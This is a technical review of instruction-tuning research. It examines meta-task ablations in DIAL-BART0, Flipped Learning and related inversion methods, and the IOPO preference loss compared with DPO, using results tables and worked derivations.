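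A narrow range is also hard to interpret, because a model that ignores the wording will score about the same whatever the instruction is. Changing what the instruction means would be more informative. Webson and Pavlick did this with misleading templates. Gupta and colleagues cite those experiments as a reason for introducing the meta-tasks, but report no such test of their own models. A simple version would be to keep the dialogue and the four replies but ask for the least relevant reply. A model that responds only to the format would still choose the most relevant one.

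### Why written replies scored slightly higher without the meta-tasks

All seven measures of overlap and coherence rose slightly, by 0.7 to 2.0 points, when Gupta and colleagues removed the meta-tasks. The measures aren't independent, because they were all computed from the same two sets of replies. The model also generated its replies partly at random, which adds some noise.

The scores for using background knowledge are a poor guide to instruction following. The full model had the lowest F1 score of the five trained versions in the ablation table, and the version with no instructions had the highest. Even a model trained on 5,000 examples of this task reached only 30.9. The range is so narrow that a benefit from any component would be hard to detect.

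In the "begins with" results, the measures moved in opposite directions. Without the meta-tasks, fewer replies met the requirement, but they resembled the reference replies more closely. If both changes are real, the meta-tasks made the model slightly better at following the instruction and slightly worse at imitating the data. Part of the reason may be limited capacity, which Wei and colleagues suspected in small instruction-tuned models. If so, learning to answer with letters and yes or no would leave the model somewhat less capacity for learning to write.

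Gupta and colleagues also had DIAL-BART0 judge whether a reply was relevant to a dialogue, and used its probability of answering "yes" as a score. Across 13 datasets, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.421 with human ratings, compared with 0.346 for the best earlier metric in the comparison and an average of 0.522 for the best results from a competition on the same data. Adding a few more tasks to the training mix lowered the model's performance on this test. The test closely resembles the instruction binary task, since both require a yes or no on whether two texts fit together, so it would have been a good place to try the model without that meta-task, but they report no such version.

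### Comparisons that are missing

Gupta and colleagues removed both meta-tasks at once, so the ablation can't show which one mattered. If practice with options is the main explanation, instruction selection should account for most of the effect on response selection, and the binary task should add little. They also don't report how well the model performed on the meta-tasks. If it did well only when the distractors had the wrong format, the gains would be hard to attribute to understanding instructions.

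They also don't describe any control for the amount of training data. In their own results, average performance on unseen tasks rises sharply until there are 20 to 25 training tasks and then more slowly, so two additional tasks of any kind might help a little. This is unlikely to explain a gain of 22 points on one task, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

The most useful control would replace instruction selection with another multiple-choice exercise of the same size, such as choosing the correct summary of a dialogue from four options. The options would be just as long and the answers would still be letters, but the instruction would never change. If the score on response selection stayed near 66.7, practice with options would be enough to explain the result. If it fell towards 44.5, the match between instructions and outputs would matter.

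The ablation also covers only the smaller model. The larger T0 scored 45.9 on response selection before any dialogue training, slightly above the smaller model trained without meta-tasks. GPT-3, also with no dialogue training, scored 57.5 on a sample of 200 examples. T0 reached 74.4 after dialogue training, but there is no version trained without meta-tasks to compare it with. A stronger starting model probably has less to gain from meta-tasks, particularly if they help mostly by giving practice at multiple choice.

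These experiments would need little computing power, since Gupta and colleagues trained DIAL-BART0 on two Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics cards. Their released code has separate size settings for the meta-tasks, so anyone could train on only one of them. The code also comes with links to the models from the main experiment. The versions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, are more accessible but less suitable, because they were trained on every task in the collection, so none of the six is unseen.

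### Few-shot fine-tuning

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a few examples of the test tasks would help. They mixed 100 random training examples of each test task into the ordinary training data in one version and 5,000 in another.

| Test task | No examples | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response selection, accuracy | 66.7 | 77.1 | 90.7 |
| Answer selection, accuracy | 59.5 | 69.1 | 83.3 |
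| Relation classification, accuracy | 17.8 | 28.0 | 62.7 |
| Fact checking, accuracy | 35.6 | 43.0 | 77.4 |
| Begins with a phrase, accuracy | 56.3 | 72.2 | 83.7 |
| Uses background knowledge, F1 | 27.8 | 27.9 | 30.9 |

Training on 100 examples raised every accuracy score by 7 to 16 points, which shows that a model with broad instruction tuning can learn quickly from a few examples. The meta-tasks' contribution is unclear because Gupta and colleagues didn't train a version with the 100 examples and no meta-tasks.

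That version would also help decide between the two explanations. A hundred examples of response selection would give the model direct practice at choosing from long options. If this is mainly what the meta-tasks taught, most of the 22-point gap should disappear. If the gap remained, that would suggest the meta-tasks had taught something the model could not easily learn from a hundred examples of the task.

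Few-shot fine-tuning also makes the instruction less necessary, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect. This reason is weaker here than in fine-tuning on a single task, because the 100 examples were mixed with many other tasks.

Gupta and colleagues ran three further few-shot experiments on established dialogue problems. One was intent detection on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' requests, where the model names what the customer wants. They report good few-shot performance on tasks including intent prediction.

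The second test was slot filling on DSTC8, where the model extracts details such as dates and places from conversations about buses, events, homes and rental cars. The model trained on 25% of the available training data, a generous amount for a few-shot test, and the reported improvement over the baseline was significant. In a related zero-shot test on restaurant bookings, the model beat earlier work by 36.9 points. It had already trained on several other slot-filling datasets, so only the data were new to it.

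The third used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about travel and local services. The model must track everything the user has asked for so far, and joint goal accuracy counts an answer as correct only when every detail is right. The baseline was the base version of PPTOD, an earlier dialogue model. Gupta and colleagues included the seven datasets PPTOD had used in DIAL-BART0's training, then trained DIAL-BART0 for 40 passes through a small part of MultiWOZ.

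| Share of MultiWOZ training data | DIAL-BART0 | PPTOD, base version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.2 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.1 | 40.2 |

DIAL-BART0 came close to PPTOD but did not beat it. Gupta and colleagues call the result competitive and describe PPTOD as twice the size of their model, although that size may be for a larger version of PPTOD than the one they compared.

None of these three experiments includes a version without meta-tasks. The baselines differ from DIAL-BART0 in several ways, including the starting model and the training data, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one difference. It's also unclear whether the DIAL-BART0 models in these experiments were trained on the meta-tasks. The lists of training tasks for each experiment omit them, but so does the list for the main experiment.

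The training mixes also differed from the one in the ablation. For slot filling, the model trained on response ranking and answer selection, and for MultiWOZ it trained on answer selection, so it would have had practice with long options even without the meta-tasks. That practice would be of limited use, because slot filling and MultiWOZ require the model to write out values.

### In-context examples

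Gupta and colleagues included no in-context examples in their prompts, so their work provides no evidence on the effect of such examples. They list this as a limitation. They cut inputs off at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), but current models accept far longer prompts, so examples would now fit.

Solved examples might make the meta-tasks less useful by making the instruction redundant, or more useful if the model has become better at working out which instruction a set of answers follows. *Find the Intention of Instruction* has a place for solved examples in its selection prompts, but it is a benchmark, so it can't measure the effect of training on the meta-tasks.

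Examples can affect how well a model follows the kind of instructions in this dialogue collection. In *CESAR*, Aksu, Hazarika and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on replies that had to begin and end with given phrases. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% with no examples to 62.1% with three. When the reply had to begin with a phrase and contain certain keywords, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.7%. Judging by the percentages, each task probably had fewer than 30 test items, so even the large increase is a rough estimate.

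### What later work did with the meta-tasks

Aksu and colleagues produced the most direct successor to the dialogue collection. They expanded it to 86 basic tasks and added 68 composite tasks, each combining two basic tasks. For example, a reply may have to begin with a given phrase and contain certain keywords. A program writes the combined instructions and uses ten rules to exclude combinations that make no sense.

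Their list of basic tasks contains neither meta-task. They don't explain the omission or test its effect, so it isn't evidence that the meta-tasks had failed. One of the researchers, Shikib Mehri, also worked on the original collection, so the team must have known about the meta-tasks. The new design would have made them awkward to include. Its instructions follow a standard pattern for filling in a named field from other named fields, and the details of the task appear elsewhere in the prompt. Many tasks would therefore have nearly identical instructions, and choosing between them would test very little.

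The composite tasks are a more direct way to make a model attend to several requirements, because it has to carry them out. Aksu and colleagues first tried the idea on four basic tasks with a version of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model. They compared training on basic tasks alone with training on a mixture of basic and composite tasks. Both used the same amount of data and number of training steps, but the meta-task ablation has no comparable control. The mixture gave better results on composite tasks at every data size from 12,000 to 100,000 examples.

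They then trained two versions of a larger Flan model, one on the original collection and one on the expanded collection.

| Two requirements in one instruction | Original collection | Expanded collection |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with a phrase, end with a phrase | 70.1 | 75.2 |
| Begin with a phrase, include keywords | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| End with a phrase, include keywords | 58.0 | 62.7 |
| Include keywords, keep to a given length | 44.4 | 68.6 |

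The gains are about five points in the first three rows. The much larger gain in the last row is partly due to the length requirement. The expanded collection has tasks that require a short, medium or long reply, while the original specifies a number of words. On length alone, the two versions scored 53.3 and 83.0.

The benefit was less consistent for combinations missing from training. In a smaller experiment, Aksu and colleagues trained one model on four basic tasks and another on the same four plus three combinations. They tested both on three pairs of requirements that neither model had practised together. The second model scored 2.7 and 1.7 points higher than the first on two pairs, and 4.2 points lower on the third. Direct practice with combined instructions therefore did not reliably help with new combinations, which is a reason for caution about meta-tasks, since they provide less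 direct practice.

They also found a weakness in the "begins with" measure, which they took from Gupta and colleagues. The datasets put a space before punctuation marks, and the measure requires an exact match. ChatGPT often left the space out and lost credit for replies that any reader would accept. This may partly explain why GPT-3 scored only 16.5 on that task in the original experiments. It shouldn't affect the meta-task ablation, because both versions of DIAL-BART0 had learned from data with the same spacing.

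OPT-IML, a family of instruction-tuned models with 30 to 175 billion parameters, may have reused these tasks on a larger scale. Aksu and colleagues list "meta tasks" among OPT-IML's training objectives without describing them. The term could refer to exercises about instructions, but researchers also use "meta" for training a model to learn from examples in its prompt, so the term alone doesn't show that OPT-IML used instruction selection.

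No one appears to have published a replication of the meta-task ablation, on the original models or on newer ones. The closest work in purpose is a preparatory stage that Yin and colleagues call meta-tuning. They rewrote each task definition as three short entries, describing the input, the action and the output. Before ordinary instruction tuning, the model saw two solved examples of a task and had to write one of these entries, without a list of candidates to choose from. Both stages used the same solved examples.

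## Generating the instruction from the input and answer

Instruction selection gives the model a list of candidates, and without that list the model has to write the instruction itself. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2022) built an instruction-tuning method on this in *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners*. Their model learns to write the instruction from an input and its answer. To answer a new question, it tries each permitted answer and picks the one that makes the given instruction most probable. The method did well on unseen tasks by the standards of 2022, but much of the gain seems to come from coping with unfamiliar answer words rather than from understanding instructions better.

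### Three ways to choose an answer

Suppose the answer must come from a fixed list of options, or labels, such as "yes" and "no". Write I for the instruction, x for the input and l for a label. The usual rule, called direct, picks the label with the highest P(l | I, x). Bayes' theorem allows two other routes to the same choice:

P(l | I, x) = P(I, x | l) P(l) / P(I, x)

P(l | I, x) = P(I | x, l) P(l | x) / P(I | x)

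The denominators are the same for every label, so they don't affect the choice. Each route then needs one assumption to remove the extra term.

| Rule | Pick the label with the highest | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | P(l \| I, x) | None |
| Noisy channel | P(I, x \| l) | Labels are equally likely overall |
| Flipped | P(I \| x, l) | Labels are equally likely given the input |

The channel rule is much older than language models and was most successful in machine translation. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) applied it to GPT-2 with 16 in-context examples in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*. They thought it might give a stronger signal when examples are scarce, because a channel model has to predict every word of the input. Across eleven datasets, their best channel model beat the best direct one by 3.1 points on average, and by 7.2 points in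 the worst case across different label words and sets of examples.

The flipped rule chooses the label that makes the instruction most probable, given the input. One input in Ye and colleagues' paper is the pair of sentences "The girl was found in Drummondville" and "Drummondville contains the girl". An instruction might ask whether the second follows from the first. If the model gives this instruction a probability of 0.06 when the label is "yes" and 0.02 when it is "no", the flipped rule answers "yes". (Real probabilities for a whole sentence are far smaller, but only the ratio matters.) If both labels were equally likely given the input, the probability of "yes" would be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%, and the direct rule would also answer "yes".

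Now suppose that "no" is four times as likely as "yes" for inputs like this one, before anyone reads the instruction. The products are 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 for "yes" and 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 for "no", so "yes" has a probability of only 43%. The direct rule would answer "no", but the flipped rule still answers "yes". Rearranging Bayes' theorem explains the disagreement:

P(I | x, l) = P(I | x) × P(l | I, x) / P(l | x)

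The flipped rule picks the label whose probability rises by the largest factor when the instruction is added. Here "yes" rises from 20% to 43% and "no" falls from 80% to 57%, so the rule picks "yes". This is an appealing remedy for the shortcut because it cancels out whatever the input suggests by itself, but it can also discard useful knowledge. In a multiple-choice quiz, if the question counts as part of the input, the right answer is already the most likely before the model reads "choose the correct option", and the instruction hardly raises its probability.

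### The likelihood and unlikelihood losses

The instruction's words often surround the input, so Ye and colleagues replaced them with placeholders and trained the model to fill these in. The first loss is the ordinary one, summed over the tokens I₁, I₂, … of the instruction, with the correct label c in view:

L_LM = −Σₜ log P(Iₜ | x, c, earlier tokens of I)

In preliminary experiments, a model trained only on this loss generated the same instruction whether or not the label suited the input. Such a model is useless for choosing a label, because P(I | x, yes) and P(I | x, no) are about equal. Ye and colleagues suspected shortcut learning, and the entropy argument from instruction tuning supports this explanation. When the input reveals the dataset, the model can generate that dataset's instruction without using the label. The training data also contains no wrong labels, so the model isn't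 trained to treat them differently.

The second loss supplies the wrong labels. For each example, Ye and colleagues drew an incorrect label w at random and penalised the model for giving the instruction a high probability:

L_UL = −Σₜ log(1 − P(Iₜ | x, w, earlier tokens of I))

The total loss is L_LM + λL_UL, with λ set to 3. Welleck and colleagues introduced this kind of unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. Their version lowers the probability of words already in the text.

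With the second loss, a model can no longer ignore the label without raising its loss. Suppose the input determines the instruction, and a model that ignores the label gives the next token the same probability p whatever the label is. Its loss on that token is −ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which has a minimum of about 2.25 nats at p = ¼. A model that uses the label can bring the loss close to zero.

With λ = 1, the loss on each token would have the same form as in the instruction binary task, but the binary task creates mismatches by swapping the instruction, while Flipped Learning swaps the answer. If the input reveals the task, a model can spot a wrong answer by knowing which answers are right for inputs of that kind, without understanding the instruction. The unlikelihood loss therefore forces the model to use the label but doesn't remove the original shortcut.

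### Results on unseen tasks

Ye and colleagues trained T5 models on 20 of the 38 datasets used for T0, covering sentiment, paraphrase, topic classification and multiple-choice questions, with about 5% of T0's training compute. They also trained 3-billion-parameter direct and channel models on the same datasets for the same number of steps. They tested the models on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, with one instruction per task, and on 14 common English tasks with several wordings of the instruction per task. All scores below are zero-shot, and the spread is the average standard deviation across wordings on the English tasks.

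| Model | BIG-bench tasks | English tasks | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3B | 42.56 | 46.16 | 4.74 |
| Direct, 3B | 43.75 | 52.54 | 4.36 |
| Channel, 3B | 38.07 | 36.00 | 4.58 |
| Flipped, 3B | 48.57 | 55.69 | 3.29 |
| T0, 11B | 46.79 | 57.51 | 5.24 |
| Flipped, 11B | 55.17 | 59.24 | 3.11 |

The larger flipped model also beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and scored 45.48 on the BIG-bench tasks with three in-context examples. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and one example, did better, scoring 60.80.

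The BIG-bench results vary a lot between tasks. At 3 billion parameters, the flipped model scored below the direct one on five of the 14 tasks, and two tasks accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. One of them, Novel Concepts, appears to have only 32 questions, judging by the percentages. The direct model got one right and the flipped model eight. Without those two tasks, the average gain falls from 4.8 points to 2.0.

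The comparison at 11 billion parameters is harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues trained no direct model of that size. Their smaller direct model used the same kind of loss as T0-3B but beat it by 6.4 points on the English tasks because of a different training set-up. That is twice the 3.2 points they gained by flipping. Some of the flipped model's lead over T0-11B may also come from the training set-up.

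Even in the 3B comparison, the models differ in more than the direction of prediction. The flipped model started from the original T5, while the direct and channel models started from a version trained further on ordinary text prediction. Ye and colleagues used different starting points because each method did poorly from the other's. The learning rates also differed. The difference in scores therefore isn't purely due to flipping.

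The channel model's poor results are surprising given Min and colleagues' success. Ye and colleagues suggest that writing a question-like instruction from only an answer is unnatural for a model. It is hard to generate a particular pair of sentences about Drummondville from "yes" alone, especially without solved examples.

The flipped model did much worse without the unlikelihood loss. Adding the loss to direct training lowered classification scores and raised multiple-choice scores only marginally, so extra training against wrong answers doesn't by itself explain the flipped model's gains. This isn't very surprising, because direct training already lowers the probability of wrong labels when it raises the probability of the right one.

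### New labels or better understanding

Ye and colleagues attribute the gains to how the models use labels. A direct model learns to produce particular words, such as "yes" and "no", and may keep producing them when a new task needs others. A flipped model only reads the label, so an unfamiliar label should affect it less. They noticed that T0 and the direct model favoured "yes" and "no" on tasks that also allow "maybe", while the flipped model spread its answers more evenly.

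To test this, they replaced the labels of five datasets with 20 sets of words similar in meaning to the originals, such as "agree" and "disagree" or "yep" and "nope". Averaged over the 20 sets, the flipped 3B model led the direct one by 16.4 points on RTE, an inference dataset, and by 13.5 and 7.8 on two other unseen tasks. The gap was larger on two datasets that both models had trained on (20.7 points for film reviews and 34.7 for paraphrases). The direct model had learned these tasks but often couldn't do them with new answer words. With the best set of labels, usually "yes" and "no", the direct models did better than the flipped one.

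This is strong evidence for the label explanation. If Flipped Learning had mainly improved understanding of instructions, it should also have helped when the labels were familiar. On the three unseen English tasks with "yes" and "no" as labels, the flipped 3B model scored 1.8 points below the direct one on RTE and only 2.5 and 0.9 points above it on the others. At 11B, the flipped model scored 8 to 12 points below T0 on all three.

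The label explanation doesn't account for all the results. Multiple-choice tasks have new options in every question, yet the flipped 3B model's lead over the direct one ranged from 10 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, to 0.3 on both COPA and ARC-Challenge. A simple preference for familiar labels also can't be the only problem with direct models. Calibration, a standard correction, divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives it for an empty input. When Ye and colleagues applied it to T0-3B, scores fell from 36.8 to 33.6 on classification and from 55.5 to 46.4 on multiple choice.

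The two explanations also overlap, since matching "agree" to a question about whether one sentence follows from another takes some understanding of both the answer and the question. But the smaller spread in scores across wordings is weak evidence of understanding because, as with the dialogue models, paying little attention to the instruction would also keep scores steady. Ye and colleagues don't report a test that would separate the two explanations by changing what the instruction asks for.

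### Answers that aren't on a list

The flipped rule and the main training both need answer options to compare, so the main training left out free-form tasks, which have no wrong labels. For a later version trained on 52 datasets, Ye and colleagues included these tasks by taking a wrong answer from another example in the same dataset. This improved results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects. Testing on free-form tasks still required a list of options, which they suggested another language model could write.

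Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*. An ordinary model writes several responses, and a second model scores how probable the request is given each one. Their best scorer was trained on text with the tokens in reverse order. Picking the response with the best score raised win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, by up to 5% over picking by the first model's own probabilities. Because they treat the instruction and input as one piece of text, their method is nearer to the channel rule than to the flipped one. The method also avoids the assumption about equally likely answers, since the first model rarely generates an answer to which it assigns a low probability.

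The closest recent successor is FLIP (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*), which turns the idea into a reward. A small model reads a response and guesses the instruction behind it, and the reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. The guessing model needs no special training. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters on picking the best of four responses, where chance is 25%, and compared FLIP with asking the same models to judge the responses.

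| Kind of test | FLIP | Best judging method on average |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6 | 27.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| Following precise instructions | 23.3 | 18.0 |

FLIP is good at catching responses that answer a different question, but not much else. It scored below chance on precise instructions, the result that matters most for instruction following. A likely reason is that many requirements can't be inferred from the response. An 80-word reply may satisfy a 100-word limit, but nobody could guess the limit from the reply. One-word answers are even less informative, and Wang and colleagues excluded them. FLIP's advantage also shrinks in strong models. On the topic test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77.7 with FLIP and 76 as a judge.

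They then used FLIP to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 75.4 to 81.3, compared with 78.0 when the same reward model acted as a judge. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 78.6 and 78.2. It is odd that the IFEval score improved at all when FLIP ranks such responses so badly. Perhaps the model needed, in part, to learn to stick to the request.

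### Other uses of inversion

Inverting an example can change what the final model practises, or it can just be a way of making data. The Flan Collection, a large set of instruction-tuning data from Google, uses inverted examples as practice, with some tasks that give the model an answer and ask for the question. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model with and without these tasks. Removing them lowered its zero-shot score on MMLU from 50.3 to 41.7, the largest drop among the four components they removed, but left zero-shot scores on familiar tasks unchanged at 73.8. In these tasks, the model writes the input, not the instruction, and at test time it answers directly. The gain may come just from a greater variety of tasks, which is how Longpre and colleagues present it.

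Robot training offers a case closer to Flipped Learning. To make a robot model use its commands, Lian and colleagues added this term to the training objective, to be made as large as possible:

log P(instruction | action, scene) − log P(instruction | scene)

By Bayes' theorem, this equals the log of the factor by which the instruction raises the probability of the action, and the flipped rule uses the same factor to make its choice. The implementation blocks the gradient of the second term of the difference, so that the model can't raise the difference by getting worse at language. This objective therefore only trains the model to predict the instruction, and the robot still chooses its actions directly. Success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, although the new model also differed from the baseline in architecture.

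Results from other classifiers suggest that inversion may resist shortcuts. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained models to generate the input from the label, as in the channel rule, and compared them with ordinary classifiers on five datasets with misleading cues. On online comments, the generative approach raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4%, but lowered overall accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. They argue that an ordinary classifier stops learning once an easy cue predicts the label, while a model of the whole input has to keep learning. Flipped Learning gets less of this benefit because an instruction is short and often predictable from the input.

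In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) did no training. They showed models five solved examples of a task and asked what the instruction had been, then scored each guess by giving it to a model as a prompt and checking the answers. Over 24 simple tasks, people's instructions scored 66.4, InstructGPT's 43.6 and the original GPT-3's 6.5. They also pointed out that one example can fit several instructions. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the task could be to list the words containing a T or the words with three letters. Distractors can turn out to be correct for the same reason, and a model that writes instructions from single examples can't avoid this ambiguity.

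Instruction backtranslation generates instructions to make training data. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Meta trained a separate model on 3,200 examples to write instructions for passages of web text. They then trained the final model to produce the passages from the instructions. Training on all 502,000 new pairs didn't improve the model, but training on the roughly 42,000 that an earlier version rated highest did. The final model never practises writing instructions, so its success isn't evidence that such practice helps.

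More recent work mostly follows this pattern. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, removed the need for starting examples by training two models on each other's output, one writing questions and the other writing answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the resulting data averaged 53.2 on four benchmarks, close to the 55.0 it reached when trained on the original pairs. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a filter for synthetic data in which a model predicts the question from an answer and compares it with the real one. When a response meets only some of an instruction's constraints, the method in *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) rewrites the instruction to include only those constraints, then trains the policy on the new pair as a success. This requires knowing exactly which constraints the response met, and the original and rewritten instructions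 differ only in the constraints it missed.

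## Training on pairs of nearly identical instructions

If one instruction asks for a blog post of at most 200 words and another asks for at least 400, only the length of a post shows which instruction it fits. Several training methods use pairs like this to make a model attend to details. Input-Output Preference Optimization (IOPO) trains a model to match two similar instructions with their two responses. It did better than standard preference training, but nearly half of the gain came from the paired data. The "input preference" in its name is the ordinary preference terms added in a different order.

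### Why small differences are the harder test

Instructions from unrelated tasks are easy distractors, and models seem to have little left to learn from them. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to tell examples of different tasks apart. The loss fell quickly, but the model became only slightly more robust. They attribute this to models already representing different tasks very differently.

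Small changes still cause failures in much stronger models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds nine close variants of every prompt in IFEval. Some reword the prompt, some add a compatible requirement and some change a detail such as the word limit. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions of only 78.4%. Part of that drop is expected because ten versions give a model more chances to fail. If it failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B gives stronger evidence, because changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail.

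Models also struggle to choose between similar instructions when asked directly. *Suri* (2024), a study of long-form writing, describes a test of instruction selection with a single hard distractor. Five models saw a text, its correct instruction and a corrupted version of that instruction, and had to pick the one that fitted the text. All five always picked the first one, including a model that had trained on pairs of correct and corrupted instructions. That training may have taught the model nothing about the difference, or a strong bias towards the first option may have hidden what it had learned. Measuring whether the bias was weaker when the corrupted instruction came first would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

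### Direct preference optimisation

IOPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on such comparisons and then used reinforcement learning. DPO needs neither, because it treats the change in a response's probability during training as the reward:

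r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The difference between the two rewards is the margin. At the start both rewards are zero, so σ is ½ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 10 and that of the rejected one falls by 10. The margin is then 2 and the loss is 0.13. Training puts the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

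The full expression for the reward has another term, β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. DPO can leave it out because it cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, but it remains when one response is compared under two different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that preferences between responses to the same prompt determine the rewards only up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Ordinary preference data therefore can't determine whether a response fits one instruction better than another.

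Ordinary DPO also allows a version of the original shortcut. If each pair of responses appears with only one instruction, a model can lower the loss by learning what better responses generally look like, without checking them against the instruction.

### How IOPO builds its pairs

For *IOPO*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) first created TRACE, a dataset with 119,345 training instructions and 1,042 test instructions. They had Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large open model, add constraints to simple instructions. The constraints cover content, situation, style, format and examples. Training instructions have 4.4 constraints on average and at most 15. The same model wrote and scored the responses, and the researchers kept only those with full marks on every constraint. People checked the test set but not the training set.

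Each pair starts with an instruction x₁ and its response y₁. Qwen2-72B-Instruct adds, deletes or revises constraints in x₁ to make a second instruction, x₂, that y₁ does not comply with. It then writes a response y₂ to x₂, and again only responses with full marks stay in the data. The matched pairings are x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, and the crossed pairings are x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁.

But the crossed pairings aren't always wrong. If x₂ only adds a constraint, y₂ must still meet everything in x₁, so it is also a correct response to x₁. If x₂ only deletes a constraint, y₁ still meets all the remaining ones, so the request to make it fail can't be met. Only revising a constraint can make both crossed pairings wrong. Zhang and colleagues choose between the three operations at random with equal probability, so this problem could affect up to two thirds of the data. They have the model check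 each group of four pairings at the end, which may remove some of these cases.

This is the earlier problem of distractors that are not wrong. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) deals with it more directly, by building preference pairs based on whether responses suit an original instruction, an altered one or both. The method improved results on four instruction-following benchmarks, with DPO and with another preference method, KTO.

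### What the IOPO loss reduces to

The loss uses four DPO rewards, one for each pairing. The values below are made up for illustration.

| | Response y₁ | Response y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction x₁ | a = 0.6 | b = 0.2 |
| Instruction x₂ | c = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues combine them into two quantities:

Π₁ = (a − b) + (a − c) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

Π₂ = (d − c) + (d − b) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

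The loss is −log σ(½(Π₁ + Π₂)). They call a − b and d − c output preferences, because each compares two responses to one instruction. They call a − c and d − b input preferences, because each compares two instructions for one response. But the quantity inside the sigmoid simplifies to

½(Π₁ + Π₂) = a + d − b − c = 0.6

This is (a − b) + (d − c), the sum of two ordinary DPO margins. It is also (a − c) + (d − b), the sum of the two input preferences. The two sums are equal, so averaging them gives the same result as using either one alone, and the input preference adds no new term to the loss. The prompt terms also cancel, because each instruction appears once in the matched pairings and once in the crossed ones.

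IOPO still differs from running DPO on both pairs, because it applies one sigmoid to the sum of the two margins instead of one to each margin. If the margins are −1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, their sum is 2 and the IOPO loss is only 0.13, so the model learns little from the group. Separate DPO losses would be 1.31 and 0.05, so training would concentrate on the first pair.

Pooling the margins helps when x₂ adds a constraint to x₁. In that case y₂ is also a correct response to x₁, so there is no good reason to rank it below y₁, but separate DPO losses would keep training the model to do so. IOPO can reach a low loss by making y₁ improbable under x₂, where y₁ is wrong. However, a large margin on one instruction can also keep the loss low when the model makes a real mistake on the other.

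Neither version rewards a model for ignoring the instruction. For such a model, a equals c and b equals d, so a + d − b − c is zero and the IOPO loss stays at 0.69. With separate losses, any preference for y₁ that lowers the loss under x₁ raises it under x₂, and the average can't fall below 0.69 either. Both versions prevent the shortcut by using both responses with both instructions, as in the example of film reviews that sometimes came with a request for French.

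The input differences are also closely related to instruction selection, because raising a − c makes y₁ stronger evidence for x₁ over x₂. Unlike the meta-task, IOPO does this by directly changing the probabilities the model uses to write its responses.

### How much of the gain comes from the data

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on TRACE and three other benchmarks: IFEval, CFBench and ComplexBench. On TRACE, IOPO beat supervised fine-tuning by an average of 8.15 points and DPO by 2.18. On the other benchmarks, the average gains were 5.91 and 2.83. Weighting TRACE and the other benchmarks as a group equally gives overall gains of 7.03 and 2.51.

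The DPO model in this comparison trained on different pairs, whose rejected responses came from asking Qwen2-72B-Instruct for a worse answer to the same instruction. The 2.51-point gain therefore reflects both different data and a different loss. The ablations separate these effects by keeping the paired data and using only the output margins or only the input margins. The averages below are over all eight measures that Zhang and colleagues report.

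| Training | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 58.5 | 61.3 | 51.6 | 74.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.7 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 71.0 |
| DPO with "worse" answers | 63.9 | 69.5 | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| Paired data, output margins only | 65.2 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 77.9 |
| Paired data, input margins only | 64.6 | 70.7 | 55.1 | 77.3 |
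| IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 | 59.9 | 78.2 |

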